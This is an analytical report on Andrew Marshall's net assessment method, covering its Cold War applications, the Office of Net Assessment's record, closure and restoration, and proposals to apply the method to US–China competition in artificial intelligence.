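# Andrew Marshall's net assessment method and the US–China competition in AI

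## Where net assessment came from and how one is made

Net assessment is a way of comparing two rivals over a long period. The analyst asks how each side's strengths, weaknesses, habits and plans interact with the other's, and where the balance between them is heading. American defence analysts developed the method during the Cold War to judge the military competition with the Soviet Union. The work was based in the Office of Net Assessment (ONA), a small Pentagon office that the US defence secretary abolished in 2025 and later restored with a reduced budget. Several writers have proposed applying the method to the US–China competition in artificial intelligence (AI).

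Andrew Marshall (1921–2019), an economist trained at the University of Chicago, was the principal developer of net assessment. In 1949 he joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, where he worked on nuclear strategy and Soviet military decisions. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) dates his move to the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which serves the president, to 1972. There he led a Net Assessment Group under Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. According to the chronology in Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973), a file of memoranda by both men, Marshall's group proposed a first study in August 1972. The defence secretary objected, partly because no well-understood method existed. In March 1973 Marshall suggested that the NSC drop the effort if nothing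 began within a couple of months. The first order for a national net assessment came that September, and in October Marshall became director of the Office of Net Assessment (ONA), a post he held until January 2015.

### Why force counts were not enough

In the 1960s, a military balance was usually stated as a capability count, which is a list of what each side owned, such as men under arms, divisions, bombers, ships and budgets. Marshall (1966) objected in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, a RAND paper, that such a count "says nothing about the actual capabilities" of one country's forces to deal with another's. He argued that military power exists only in relation to a particular opponent in a particular contingency, and that geography, bases and supply heavily affect the result. Military power may not even be transitive. If A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A is not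 necessarily stronger than C.

His example was France in 1940, where the German army quickly defeated French and British forces of comparable size and equipment. Skypek adds that the Allies had the larger force overall but were outnumbered in the sector where the main breakthrough came. He also notes that states with larger forces have won most of their wars. Force counts are therefore informative, but they leave out doctrine, training, leadership and where the forces meet.

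Marshall also thought that counting distorted planning. If an opponent bought bombers, American planners tended to buy more bombers, even where air defences might have served them better. He traced this "symmetry syndrome" to peacetime conditions. Matching the other side spares planners the uncertain work of calculating how a war would go, and it lets service leaders concentrate on budgets, careers and the survival of their organisations.

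That explanation rests on a broader claim about governments. Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus had reconstructed how Soviet forces developed from the end of the Second World War to the early 1960s. The record did not fit the usual Western method, which was to assume a Soviet doctrine or set of objectives and deduce the weapons from it. The atomic, missile and air defence programmes all began under Stalin, when military doctrine was stagnant. After his death doctrine was debated vigorously, but the forces changed very little. Marshall concluded that a military establishment is a bureaucracy that has several conflicting objectives and adapts as it goes, and that analysts were wrong to treat it as a single rational planner. Borrowing from research on business firms, he listed some of its limits: lower levels put only a few alternatives before the leadership, officials avoid uncertainty,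 and organisations draw sweeping lessons from a single good or bad experience.

Marshall turned this diagnosis into a programme in *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*. The report remained classified until 2010, and its summary has appeared in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972). Marshall started from the premise that the United States and the Soviet Union were in an extended contest in strategic arms, which would continue whatever the current arms control talks produced. He thought the common picture of a tightly coupled arms race, in which each side's move promptly triggers the other's, was either demonstrably false or highly questionable. The more serious classified studies pointed to slower and more complicated interactions. Marshall argued that a government in such a contest should settle its objectives, identify its advantages and steer the competition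 towards them.

Two concepts follow from this. A competitive strategy sets one's own lasting strengths against a rival's lasting weaknesses. Cost imposition means acting so that the rival spends more on its response than the action cost. The RAND summary gives the example of missiles accurate enough to destroy hardened targets. The side facing them may have to pay for elaborate protection, or retire the threatened system and lose what it invested. The rival also cannot put the money it spends on its response into something more dangerous.

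The premise that the contest is unavoidable deserves some caution, because an analyst who begins from rivalry may be slow to notice evidence that the other side is pursuing something else. Marshall proposed to test the premise against the history of the arms competition. In the same list of near-term tasks, he also proposed to develop the argument that the contest was inevitable and bring it to a wider public.

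### The steps, applied to Central Europe

Marshall left no fixed procedure, but the work can be described as a series of steps. The analyst chooses the competition and the period, describes the present balance, traces trends and identifies asymmetries. The analyst then studies how each side's organisations behave and how the rival judges the balance, states the main uncertainties, and names emerging problems and opportunities. The balance in Central Europe between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, one of the subjects Cold War assessors worked on most, illustrates what each step adds.

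A net assessor has to choose which competition to study and over what period. Skypek distinguishes geographical assessments, which cover a region such as Central Europe, from functional ones, which cover a domain such as naval or nuclear forces. The choice of period matters just as much. Bracken, a Yale professor who had long worked with the method's practitioners, observes in his guide *Net Assessment* (2006) that officials tend to think in news cycles or presidential terms and so miss slow changes. China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1980s and more than 800 twenty years later, although the change in any single year was small. In 1975, a NATO commander needed to know whether the alliance could withstand an attack the next month, while a net assessor would also ask whether doing so would be easier or harder in 1990.

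**The present balance.** By official Western figures from the mid-1970s, the Warsaw Pact had about 15,500 main battle tanks in Central Europe against NATO's 6,000, a lead of roughly 2.6 to 1. It also had more than 3,000 tactical aircraft against 1,400, and twice as many field guns. A common military rule of thumb held that an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage at the point of attack. An attacker can mass tanks in one sector while leaving others thin, so the theatre-wide ratio is a poor guide to whether an attack would succeed.

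The number of tanks a side can use depends on how ready its units are. A division that must first call up reservists and collect its trucks cannot join the first day's fighting, even though its tanks count towards the total. The assessor therefore needs a curve for each side showing the forces available one day, ten days and thirty days after mobilisation begins.

The positions of the two curves on the day of an attack depend on warning time. NATO's doctrine assumed considerable warning and a conventional opening to the war. If the Pact attacked at short notice, most American reinforcements would still be across the Atlantic, but the Pact would also be without its slower divisions. Waiting for those divisions would give NATO more to observe. The count of 15,500 doesn't show this tradeoff between more tanks and more surprise.

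Supply sets a further limit. Marshall described one attempt to measure it by drawing contour lines on a map of Asia to show how far from home the United States and China could each sustain a given number of units. The lines of equal support lay well inside the continent, further in than the usual view of Chinese advantage suggested. In Europe, American intelligence on Soviet logistics in 1974 suggested that Moscow was planning for a war of only a few weeks. If so, supplies shipped from the United States would arrive too late to make much difference, and airlift might matter most. The evidence also implies that a Pact offensive would be in trouble if it had not succeeded within those weeks.

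National forces differ in training and support, and governments have different interests in different crises, so an assessor also cannot simply add up the members of each alliance. Marshall thought that predicting how alliances would behave in war was far beyond what analysts could do at the time.

**Trends.** A balance that looks tolerable may be getting worse. In a threat assessment written to prepare for arms control talks, NATO (1981) described an across-the-board expansion and modernisation of Soviet forces since 1965 and expected it to continue despite economic, energy and demographic problems. The Soviet Union dissolved ten years later. Projecting a trend is easier than judging which underlying pressures will eventually change it. Marshall thought a country's forces could be forecast confidently only about four to five years ahead, because past decisions largely determine them over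 that period. Beyond that, the analyst has to understand how the rival makes decisions.

**Asymmetries.** An asymmetry is a lasting difference between rivals in resources, organisation, aims or doctrine that affects how they compete. In Central Europe, the Soviet Union could reinforce by land, while NATO's strongest member had to cross an ocean. The Warsaw Pact planned to seize the initiative and attack, while NATO planned to defend, with nuclear escalation in reserve. ONA also commissioned a RAND study of asymmetries in technology, *Workshop on Asymmetries in Exploiting Technology as Related to the U.S.-Soviet Competition*, compiled by deLeon and Digby (1976). Looking for asymmetries helps planners avoid assuming that they must match a rival's tanks with tanks of their own. A defender who needs to stop an armoured advance may do better with aircraft, anti-tank missiles or obstacles, even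 though these wouldn't narrow the gap in tank numbers.

**Organisations and perceptions.** According to Balzer (2024), Loftus and Marshall found that the memory of the German invasion inclined the Soviets to invest heavily in territorial air defence and theatre-range nuclear forces. This tendency was reinforced by the pre-eminent position of air defence, which was a separate service in the Soviet military. A competitor can use this, because bombers that keep such a service busy may draw money away from offensive weapons. Knowing how the Soviet military was organised also affects how analysts read what its officers wrote. Marshall suggested that a tank marshal who argued against shifting money to rockets was probably speaking for the tank forces, and that Western readers were wrong to take the argument as his personal view of modern war.

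The assessor then has to reconstruct the balance as the rival calculates it. In a briefing on the European balance, the CIA (1976) said the Soviets were deterred from attacking mainly by NATO's ability to escalate to nuclear war, and secondly by a conventional defence strong enough to stop them from quickly seizing substantial territory. On this reading, NATO's 6,000 tanks, backed by nuclear weapons, had to make a quick Soviet victory doubtful but did not have to defeat the 15,500 tanks they faced.

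Soviet thinking was hard to determine, however. According to the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Commentary on NATO Concepts for War in Central Europe* (1977), Pact commentators described NATO's plans differently over time and to different audiences. In the early 1960s, Soviet military spokesmen stressed a massive NATO nuclear offensive at the start of fighting. The two sides had also disagreed about what a surprise attack would look like. Marshall recounts that at a 1958 conference on the subject, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, while the Soviets held that nobody could attack without first mobilising ground forces and moving them forward. An assessor who assumed that Soviet planners shared the Western view of warning signs would have misread what alarmed them.

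**Uncertainties, problems and opportunities.** The Central European assessment also depends on several judgements that can't be made by counting forces: how long NATO governments would take to act on warning, whether the Pact's non-Soviet members would fight, how soon either side would use nuclear weapons, and how well commanders would perform. Marshall complained that standard calculations assumed equal skill on both sides, although the history of war is full of error and misguided doctrine. Analysts should state which of these judgements would reverse the assessment's conclusion if they proved wrong.

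The fuller reading suggests that NATO's problem is time, rather than the shortage of tanks that the tank count alone would suggest. NATO has to notice, decide and reinforce before a fast offensive succeeds, and the Pact has to win before problems with its supplies or allies, or the nuclear risk, undermine the offensive. Anything that shortens warning would be an emerging problem for NATO. Anything that slows the advance would be an opportunity, because the Soviet plan has the least slack in its schedule.

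### Where accounts of the method differ

Marshall's early statement of the method is a memorandum, *The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments*, usually dated to 1972, although Skypek, who quotes it, gives April 1973. Marshall defined a net assessment as a careful comparison of American weapon systems, forces and policies with those of other countries. The comparison was to cover doctrine, training, logistics, effectiveness in various environments, and the design and procurement practices that drive cost and delay. This definition supports the broad description of the balance and the attention to organisations, but it lists things to compare without prescribing an order of work.

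Bracken's account is even less like a procedure. He calls net assessment a practice, made up of skills that people can improve, and sets out six perspectives: strategic interaction, long time spans, attention to important but neglected questions, bureaucratic behaviour, asymmetries, and strategy as something with many parts that must work together. Skypek names four pillars (trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios) and considers their order unimportant. He treats scenarios as part of the assessment, while Bracken counts them among the tools, along with war games, trend analysis and considered judgement. Skypek also uses "asymmetry" to mean an area of comparative advantage, while Bracken uses it for any important difference between competitors. Bracken's wider definition is safer, because analysts often find a difference before they know whom it favours.

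This looseness makes an assessment harder to check. Two competent analysts could choose different periods, measures and scenarios, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed the method. The accounts agree only that an analyst should look at both sides together, over a long period, and treat each side as a set of organisations with their own habits.

### Diagnosis without prescription

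Marshall wanted assessors to diagnose problems and opportunities and leave recommendations to others. Skypek reports that Marshall set them simple questions about whether the United States has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting better or worse, and what its underlying causes are. Marshall thought bureaucracies tended to lose sight of such questions.

Marshall's view of organisations suggests one reason the separation mattered. If the lower levels of a bureaucracy put forward only a few options, an analysis that starts from those options is limited by them. Another reason was political. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected to civilians producing military assessments, and Marshall feared that the work would get caught up in disputes over who controlled what in the Pentagon. If the office had recommended one service's weapon over another's,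 it would have taken sides in a budget fight between services it depended on for information.

Diagnosis and prescription were never completely separate. In his 1972 report, Marshall argued for a strategy that included efforts to raise Soviet costs. In *National Security Study Memorandum 186*, Kissinger (1973) ordered the first national assessment, which was to cover the state of the competition, its trends, areas of comparative advantage, and the problems and opportunities these implied. Identifying an opportunity goes some way towards recommending that someone take it. Still, separating the two leaves the policymaker free to accept the diagnosis and choose a different remedy.

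### How it differs from neighbouring kinds of analysis

An intelligence estimate covers the other side. The CIA (1978), for example, examined Soviet views of the risks of war with NATO, Soviet objectives if war came, and the theatres in which the Pact might fight. A net assessment combines that kind of material with information on American and allied forces, plans and weaknesses. The word "net" refers to this combination, which Bracken compares to finding net profit by subtracting costs from revenue. As an example of failing to combine the two, he describes how RAND analysts in the 1950s overestimated the Soviet bomber threat because only a few intelligence officials knew that the aircraft had serious engine problems, and those officials could not discuss it. The boundary between the two kinds of study can be fine. The 1981 NATO threat assessment included some general comparisons with NATO's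 own forces, but its drafters stated that they did not mean it as a net assessment.

Systems analysis, which the Pentagon used heavily in the 1960s, compares the cost and effectiveness of alternative forces. Marshall considered its studies, which tested forces against specific contingencies, the most developed estimates of military power then available. But they were weak on how to weigh one contingency against another, and they assumed a rational opponent. In Central Europe, a systems analyst might ask which mix of aircraft and anti-tank missiles would stop a given Warsaw Pact attack most cheaply. A net assessor would ask whether the Soviets planned that attack, and how their design bureaus and services would respond to the new weapons over the following decade. Bracken notes that optimisation needs a well-structured problem, which an assessor rarely has at the start.

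An assessor may use war games. Typically one team plays Red, the adversary, another plays Blue, the home side, and a control team referees. Games can expose assumptions about how the other side thinks, but they also have a bias. Marshall observed that players in a RAND planning game called SAFE, who had no bureaucracy to contend with, designed forces that were too efficient and coherent and scrapped obsolete systems much faster than real governments do. He still wanted more such games because they show how two forces develop side by side.

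### Four terms for the AI competition

This report uses four terms to compare the United States and China in AI. A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numerical values that determine its behaviour. Compute is the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, government and armed forces.

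## What the method achieved and got wrong at the Pentagon

Most of what ONA wrote is still secret, but its main judgements on three questions are public, and outsiders can test them against later events: how heavily defence spending burdened the Soviet economy, whether American bombers led the Soviet Union to spend more on air defence, and how computers and precision weapons would change war.

### The Soviet defence burden

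A country's defence burden is its military spending as a share of national output. Marshall cared about the Soviet figure because it affected how long Moscow could keep competing. A government that already spends 20 per cent of output on its forces has much less room to spend more than one that spends 6 per cent, and any extra cost a rival can impose is harder to bear.

The official Soviet defence budget was a single, implausibly small number, so the CIA built its own estimate. Its analysts counted Soviet troops, weapons and activities, worked out what each would cost in roubles, and divided the total by an estimate of Soviet gross national product (GNP). In the early 1970s they put defence spending at roughly 6 to 8 per cent of GNP. In 1976 they raised the figure to about 11 to 13 per cent, mainly because new evidence showed that Soviet weapons cost far more roubles than they had assumed.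 Their count of Soviet forces barely changed, but the defence industry turned out to be much less efficient than they had thought.

Marshall had pressed the CIA to look again at its figures, and he thought the revised ones were still too low. They left out or undercounted some indirect costs, such as civil defence, factory capacity held idle for wartime and subsidies to allies. He also suspected that the Soviet economy was smaller than the CIA believed. Either error would make the defence burden, measured as a share of GNP, look too small. For example, if analysts put GNP at 100 units and defence at 13, they get a burden of 13 per cent. If GNP is really 80, the burden rises to about 16 per cent, and another 5 units of indirect costs take it to 22.5 per cent. By the later 1980s, when the CIA's estimate had reached about 15 to 17 per cent, Marshall thought the full burden might be 20 to 30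 per cent or higher.

Marshall's estimate that military spending placed a heavy burden on the Soviet economy strengthened the case for competitive strategies, which Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, made an official Pentagon theme in 1986. It is harder to show that the estimate changed what the Pentagon bought, because Reagan had campaigned on a military build-up that was already several years old by then.

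Soviet evidence has not produced an agreed figure. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government announced a defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles, less than a tenth of GNP. Western specialists doubted it, partly because the state set weapons prices artificially low. In his memoirs, Gorbachev later put the military sector at about 20 per cent of GNP. Because officials rather than markets set Soviet prices, archives are unlikely to yield a single true percentage. Marshall was right that the early CIA estimates were much too low, and the later evidence fits a burden in the mid-teens or somewhat above. The top of his range depends on which indirect costs are counted and remains unproven. A heavy burden also does not by itself explain why the Soviet Union collapsed when it did, since it had carried one for decades.

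### Bombers and Soviet air defence

Marshall's best-known example of cost imposition relied on the Soviet inclination towards air defence that he and Loftus had identified. Soviet borders were so long that bombers could approach from many directions. In the 1970s, when the Pentagon was debating whether to buy the B-1 bomber, Marshall argued that a credible American bomber force would keep the Soviets buying radars, interceptors and missiles that could not attack the United States.

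The Soviet spending on air defence is itself well established. Around 1980 the Soviet Union had roughly 2,500 interceptor aircraft and 10,000 surface-to-air missile launchers to protect its territory, while the United States had dismantled most of its own air defences. The American bomber force had only a few hundred aircraft.

The evidence that American policy caused this spending is much weaker. The Soviet Union had set up its separate air defence service soon after the Second World War, a quarter of a century before ONA existed. Soviet planners also had to consider British, French and other NATO aircraft, American spy planes and, from the 1960s, China. If US bomber plans drove the spending, it should have eased when those plans shrank. Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, but the Soviets kept going, and over the next few years they introduced a new long-range missile system, the S-300,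 and a new interceptor, the MiG-31. The test is imperfect, though, because Carter chose to arm older B-52 bombers with cruise missiles, which posed a different problem for Soviet air defence.

A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. Marshall needed to claim only that bombers helped to sustain the Soviet habit, not that they had created it. Measuring that effect would require Soviet planning records that showed what the General Staff would have cut without the bombers and where the money would have moved. The public case rests mainly on the pattern of spending. It also has to account for what the United States spent. Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981, and a fleet of 100 cost more than $20 billion in 1981 prices. The US Air Force wanted bombers for its own reasons, so ONA can claim only part of the credit for the decision. The net cost to each side remains uncertain.

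### The 1992 assessment of a revolution in military affairs

A revolution in military affairs is a large change in warfare that occurs when militaries combine new technology with new ways of fighting and organising. ONA got the idea partly from Soviet officers, notably Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who wrote in the late 1970s and early 1980s that long-range sensors, precision weapons and automated command could together destroy targets almost as effectively as small nuclear weapons. Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to examine whether they were right.

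Krepinevich finished *The Military-Technical Revolution: A Preliminary Assessment* in July 1992. He concluded that a military-technical revolution was in its early stages and that the 1991 Gulf War had given only a glimpse of it. He compared the period to the years between the world wars. Several countries then had tanks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans gained most from them in 1940 because they had reorganised their forces around fast armoured attacks. By this reasoning, the United States could lead in technology and still fall behind a rival with better concepts for using it. Marshall came to prefer the term "revolution in military affairs" because he thought "military-technical revolution" overemphasised technology.

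The technical part of the forecast did well. Guided weapons made up about 8 per cent of the munitions that American-led forces dropped or fired from the air in the Gulf War, and about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Baghdad fell in three weeks. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s to develop ways of winning quickly through speed, precision and surveillance, according to *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times article carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

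American forces fought an insurgency in Iraq until 2011, and the Taliban, whom they had driven from power in Afghanistan in 2001, returned to power in 2021. Precision weapons could destroy an army in the open, but they could not show soldiers which villagers were insurgents or give a new government authority. Krepinevich had written about war between advanced militaries and had not promised that precision weapons would pacify a country. That is a fair defence of his text but a weaker defence of the office's influence, because Marshall was advising a secretary who was about to fight a different kind of war.

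ONA's later work applied the same reasoning to China. If precision weapons spread, a rival could use them against the ports and airfields that American forces depend on, and China built a large missile force that could do so. The office championed a response called Air-Sea Battle. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, stealthy bombers and submarines would first blind China's long-range radars, and a larger naval assault would follow. Critics objected that striking the mainland of a nuclear power at the start of a war could cause the escalation the United States most needed to avoid. The office may have been right about the threat but backed a dangerous response to it.

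Another forecast has held up so far. In a 2016 study, ONA predicted that robotics and AI would make warfare cheaper and faster and erode the advantage of very expensive platforms. Defense One's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic* (2026) links this to Ukraine's use of drones against costly Russian ships and air defences. The same war has involved trenches and enormous quantities of ordinary artillery shells, so cheap drones have added to older ways of fighting more than they have replaced them.

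### Criticisms and replies

Secrecy makes the office's overall record impossible to audit. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official, wrote in 2019 that many of Marshall's products were highly classified and that some went to only one or two readers. A defender can reply that a frank account of American weaknesses would help the rival being assessed, and that a defense secretary may listen to bad news more readily in private. Those reasons justify hiding an assessment of a war over Taiwan, but they don't obviously justify hiding what the office bought. *Grassley Digs into Waste, Fraud and Abuse at DOD’s Office of Net Assessment* (2025), published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, recounts that the Iowa Republican asked in January 2020 for five years of contract titles and costs. ONA sent a list the next month, classified all of it, and in July refused to declassify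 it.

Long-range judgements are also hard to score. *Asia 2025*, a 1999 summer study for ONA, predicted that a strong China would challenge the existing order in East Asia and warned that a weak one might attempt military adventures abroad. Both are possible, but a forecast that predicts danger either way is nearly impossible to get wrong. Defenders answer that the method exists to improve the questions leaders ask. Thomas Mahnken's edited volume *Net Assessment and Military Strategy* (2020), several of whose contributors had worked for or with the office, presents it largely in those terms. This defence fits Marshall's preference for diagnosis, but it sets a much lower standard. An office can ask good questions and still be wrong about the balance, and the secretary who acts on its advice needs to know how often that happens.

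As Marshall's retirement approached in 2014, the political scientist Michael Desch and the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis both questioned his reputation. Desch charged that the office had tended to exaggerate threats, including China's. The Soviet case complicates this charge, because Marshall's estimate of the defence burden made the Soviet Union look more militarised but also weaker over the long run. Krepinevich, in *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, calls the office's findings on China prescient because they anticipated its military challenge by decades. China's forces did grow enormously, which supports the office's judgement about capability. That growth does not settle what Beijing intends, or whether American preparations helped persuade Chinese leaders that they needed those forces.

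Admirers have probably credited the office with too much. Krepinevich and Barry Watts, who wrote the main sympathetic biography, *The Last Warrior* (2015), had both served on Marshall's staff. They knew how the office worked and had access to people and papers that others lacked, but the office had also shaped their careers. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary by Yang Zi of RSIS, a Singapore research school, credits the office with helping the West win the Cold War but gives no evidence that distinguishes its contribution from everyone else's. Marshall's influence also rose and fell with his relationship to each secretary of defense. It seems safest to say that he changed how a number of senior officials thought, and that crediting him with a particular weapon or victory requires separate evidence.

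Others complained that ONA neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of distant threats. The reply is that thousands of Pentagon staff were already working on those wars, while ONA had about a dozen people and a mandate to look further ahead. That division of labour is reasonable, provided someone else checks whether the forces designed for a distant war suit the present one.

### Closure and restoration

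On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the Office of Net Assessment. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), his memo reassigned the civilian staff, returned military personnel to their services and told officials to end the office's contracts. He also asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office in line with his priorities. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges" and maintain accountability and efficiency. Parnell did not explain how the rebuilt office would differ from the old one.

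Grassley had been building a case against ONA since 2019. At his request, the Pentagon's inspector general examined allegations that the office had used contracts for partisan or wasteful purposes (DoD OIG, *Review of DoD Office of Net Assessment Contract Management*, 2019). The contracts at issue had gone to Stefan Halper, a professor who was also an FBI informant during the bureau's investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In a letter that July, Grassley (2019) described significant flaws in how ONA managed and oversaw contracts, and called its internal controls "weak or non-existent". He also mocked some of the research, including a workshop paper that traced American belligerency partly to Scotch-Irish culture and a study that dealt largely with Vladimir Putin's neurological development.

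Grassley's most damaging charge was that the Office of Net Assessment (ONA) had stopped producing net assessments. In *Office of Net Assessment*, Grassley (2022) told the Senate that ONA's director had reported in 2018 that it had produced none since 2007. Grassley (2020) put its average budget from 2007 to 2019 at about $17 million a year. ONA did produce many studies and war games in that period, so the charge depends on what counts as a net assessment. The method's loose definition hurt the office, because without an agreed form for the finished product, it was hard to prove that a set of specialised studies amounted to one. But the director's admission makes the criticism difficult to dismiss as a dispute over definitions.

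Politics may also have played a part. Yang notes that the day after the order, a Pentagon account on X accused ONA of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". Senator Chuck Grassley had recommended the closure to Hegseth in January, according to his office's *Grassley Praises President Trump’s Move to Shutter DOD’s Office of Net Assessment*, and he welcomed a saving of more than $20 million a year.

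The objections came mainly from people concerned about China. Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist, said the period looked a lot like the Cold War and that the department was discarding an office that had helped leaders through it. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, called the closure shortsighted. Yang warned that scattering the staff would make Washington more likely to misjudge Chinese intentions, and that analysts elsewhere might shape their findings to please the president. These objections don't address Grassley's complaint about contracts, but Hegseth could have dealt with that by changing how the office bought research.

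In October 2025 Hegseth restored a smaller ONA, with a lower rank and a reduced budget. Its standing since then is hard to establish from public records. In its August 2026 list of key officials, the Pentagon (2026) still classed the director's post as disestablished and named no successor to James Baker, who had led the office from 2015 until it closed. The Pentagon's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) includes a research line that HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis* identifies as ONA's. The line received $2.9 million in 2025 and $3.5 million in 2026, and the Pentagon has requested $3.3 million for 2027. These amounts are close to what it received in most years since 2020, so the reduction must fall mainly on other parts of the office's funding. Baker joined the AI company Anthropic in May 2026, where his work includes analysing how AI affects competition with China.

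## Proposals to use net assessment for AI competition with China

*Net Assessing American and Chinese Innovation* (Hudson, 2021) follows Marshall's method more closely than the other proposals do. It appeared on 28 May 2021 in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine about defence and foreign policy. The article calls for comparing the two countries' "innovation ecosystems", meaning the firms, universities and state agencies that turn ideas into products, and AI is only one example in it. Walter Hudson, who taught strategy at the Pentagon's National Defense University, explicitly takes his method from Marshall.

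Hudson thought that Americans did not know what either country could do. Some writers saw the United States in decline and others thought China overrated, but he regarded both views as untested hypotheses. As a historical warning, he cited the CIA's underestimate of the Soviet defence burden. He said analysts working for ONA put that burden at 15 to 50 per cent of output, though this range is wide enough to fit almost any later finding.

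### Hudson's four steps

Hudson would begin with what organisations do. Analysts would collect at least ten years of figures on research spending, separating business from government and defence from civilian. They would also count the American and Chinese firms investing in fields such as AI and record their sizes and research budgets. They would then measure results, such as science graduates, patents, published papers, high-tech exports and new companies. The most useful figures show whether firms turn patents into products, jobs and higher productivity, but Hudson concedes that these are the hardest to obtain. He suggests starting with one industry and adding others over time.

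Hudson would have analysts study plans, laws and official strategies second, because leaders' statements often differ from what is happening. In Beijing, for example, local industry has sometimes moved faster than the officials and laws meant to govern it. This order fits Marshall and Loftus's finding that Soviet weapons programmes did not follow from doctrine.

The third step is for analysts to state the limits of their knowledge. Chinese growth figures may be inflated, and American companies keep much of their information private. Finally, analysts look for asymmetries. Hudson cites estimates that information technology hardware made up more than 90 per cent of China's high-tech exports, which could mean its innovation was narrower than the export total suggested. The United States had more prestigious universities, but its number of graduate students in science and engineering appeared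 to be falling while China's was rising.

Hudson's only recommendation was to carry out the assessment, because he thought, like Marshall, that searching for solutions distorts the analysis.

His steps would produce a good description of each side but little analysis of how the two interact. He does not ask how Beijing judges the balance, or how Chinese firms and ministries would respond to American moves. This gap is serious for AI because US chip restrictions also give Chinese developers a reason to learn to work with fewer chips.

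### Other War on the Rocks articles

That effect came up in *Is China or the United States Winning the Race in AI Innovation?* (Chilukuri, Beecher and colleagues, 2025), where four experts responded to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released. Vivek Chilukuri, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged R1 comparable to OpenAI's o1 but behind its newer o3. He credited DeepSeek's more efficient algorithms, and thought that restricted access to chips had left China dependent on such improvements. He also argued that a shortage of compute would limit which models China could train and how widely it could use AI. The magazine's question calls for a comparison of capabilities, but Chilukuri also described how American policy and Chinese behaviour interact. A net assessor would go on to ask whether the chip controls will favour the United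 States more or less after ten years of such adaptation.

Joseph Webster's *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025) examines the competition through three views of AI's future. "Sprinters" expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Webster defines as human-level intelligence, to arrive soon and give lasting power to the country that gets it first. "Marathoners" expect AI to spread gradually from industry to industry, and "skeptics" think AI resembles the dot-com bubble.

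These forecasts justify very different spending. A sprinter would hoard advanced chips and might scrap a new fighter or submarine programme to pay for the race. A marathoner would build smaller data centres close to users, expand the electricity supply and work with partners such as India. A skeptic would spend the money on ships and long-range weapons. Webster recommends the marathon for now because it lets Washington speed up or slow down as evidence comes in.

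Webster's article mainly compares American strategies and never mentions Marshall or net assessment, but he does two things a net assessor should. He identifies the timing of AGI as the uncertainty that could overturn his advice. He also describes an asymmetry in aims, noting that few prominent Chinese figures publicly act as if they are sprinting to AGI, partly because the Communist Party sees it as a possible source of political instability. His August 2025 judgement that AGI was unlikely in the near term looks weaker after sixteen months of rapid progress.

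*How AI Would — and Wouldn't — Factor Into a U.S.-Chinese War*, an earlier article by Stephenson and Fedasiuk (2022), also discusses cost imposition without naming Marshall. Stephenson and Fedasiuk imagined a large war in the Indo-Pacific within the decade and found that China was investing in near-term offensive uses of AI, such as jamming radar and disrupting American networks. They thought the United States could gain more from better maintenance, logistics and coordination between its services. They did not expect AI to decide the war.

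Stephenson and Fedasiuk's main proposal was to exploit China's reliance on AI. The Pentagon would pay for research into inputs that make Chinese models fail, and it would restrict more of the Chinese military's AI suppliers. This would impose a net cost on China only if China spent more to repair a weakness than the United States spent to find it, and they estimate neither amount. A bomber fleet can force a rival to maintain thousands of missiles for decades, but China may be able to fix a flaw in a model with only some retraining, in which case the United States could end up spending more.

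### Papers that borrow one of Marshall's ideas

A paper on AI from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, written during the coronavirus pandemic, starts from Andrew Marshall's 1972 RAND report and borrows the idea of competitive strategy. The Alliance is part of the German Marshall Fund, which is named after the Marshall Plan and has no connection with Andrew Marshall. The paper recommends that democracies build on their advantages in hardware, data, talent, innovation and setting international rules. They would exploit their control of chipmaking equipment and advanced AI chips, pool non-sensitive data, exchange researchers and agree on common standards.

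Of these five, only hardware clearly uses a democratic strength against a Chinese weakness. The others would make democracies better at AI whatever China did, which may be sensible but is not a competitive strategy in Marshall's sense. The paper also counts 52 allies for the United States and one for China, but allied governments whose companies sell chipmaking equipment to China have their own reasons to hesitate about siding with the United States.

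ONA studied AI in the summer of 2016. In *National Power After AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Daniels and Chang (2021) say they benefited directly from that study. They object to analyses that treat AI only as a way to make existing aircraft, businesses and armies somewhat better. In their view, a major technology also changes what makes a country powerful.

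A new technology can create a source of power, as the internal combustion engine did with oil, or change the importance of an old one, as modern navies did by making oceans less of a barrier. It can also change what governments pursue. Before industrialisation, conquering land was a main way for a state to grow richer, but afterwards it could do so by raising its own productivity. Matthew Daniels and Ben Chang compare the importance of each source of power to a coefficient in an equation. If AI doubles the coefficient on compute, a country with many chips gains on its rival without buying more.

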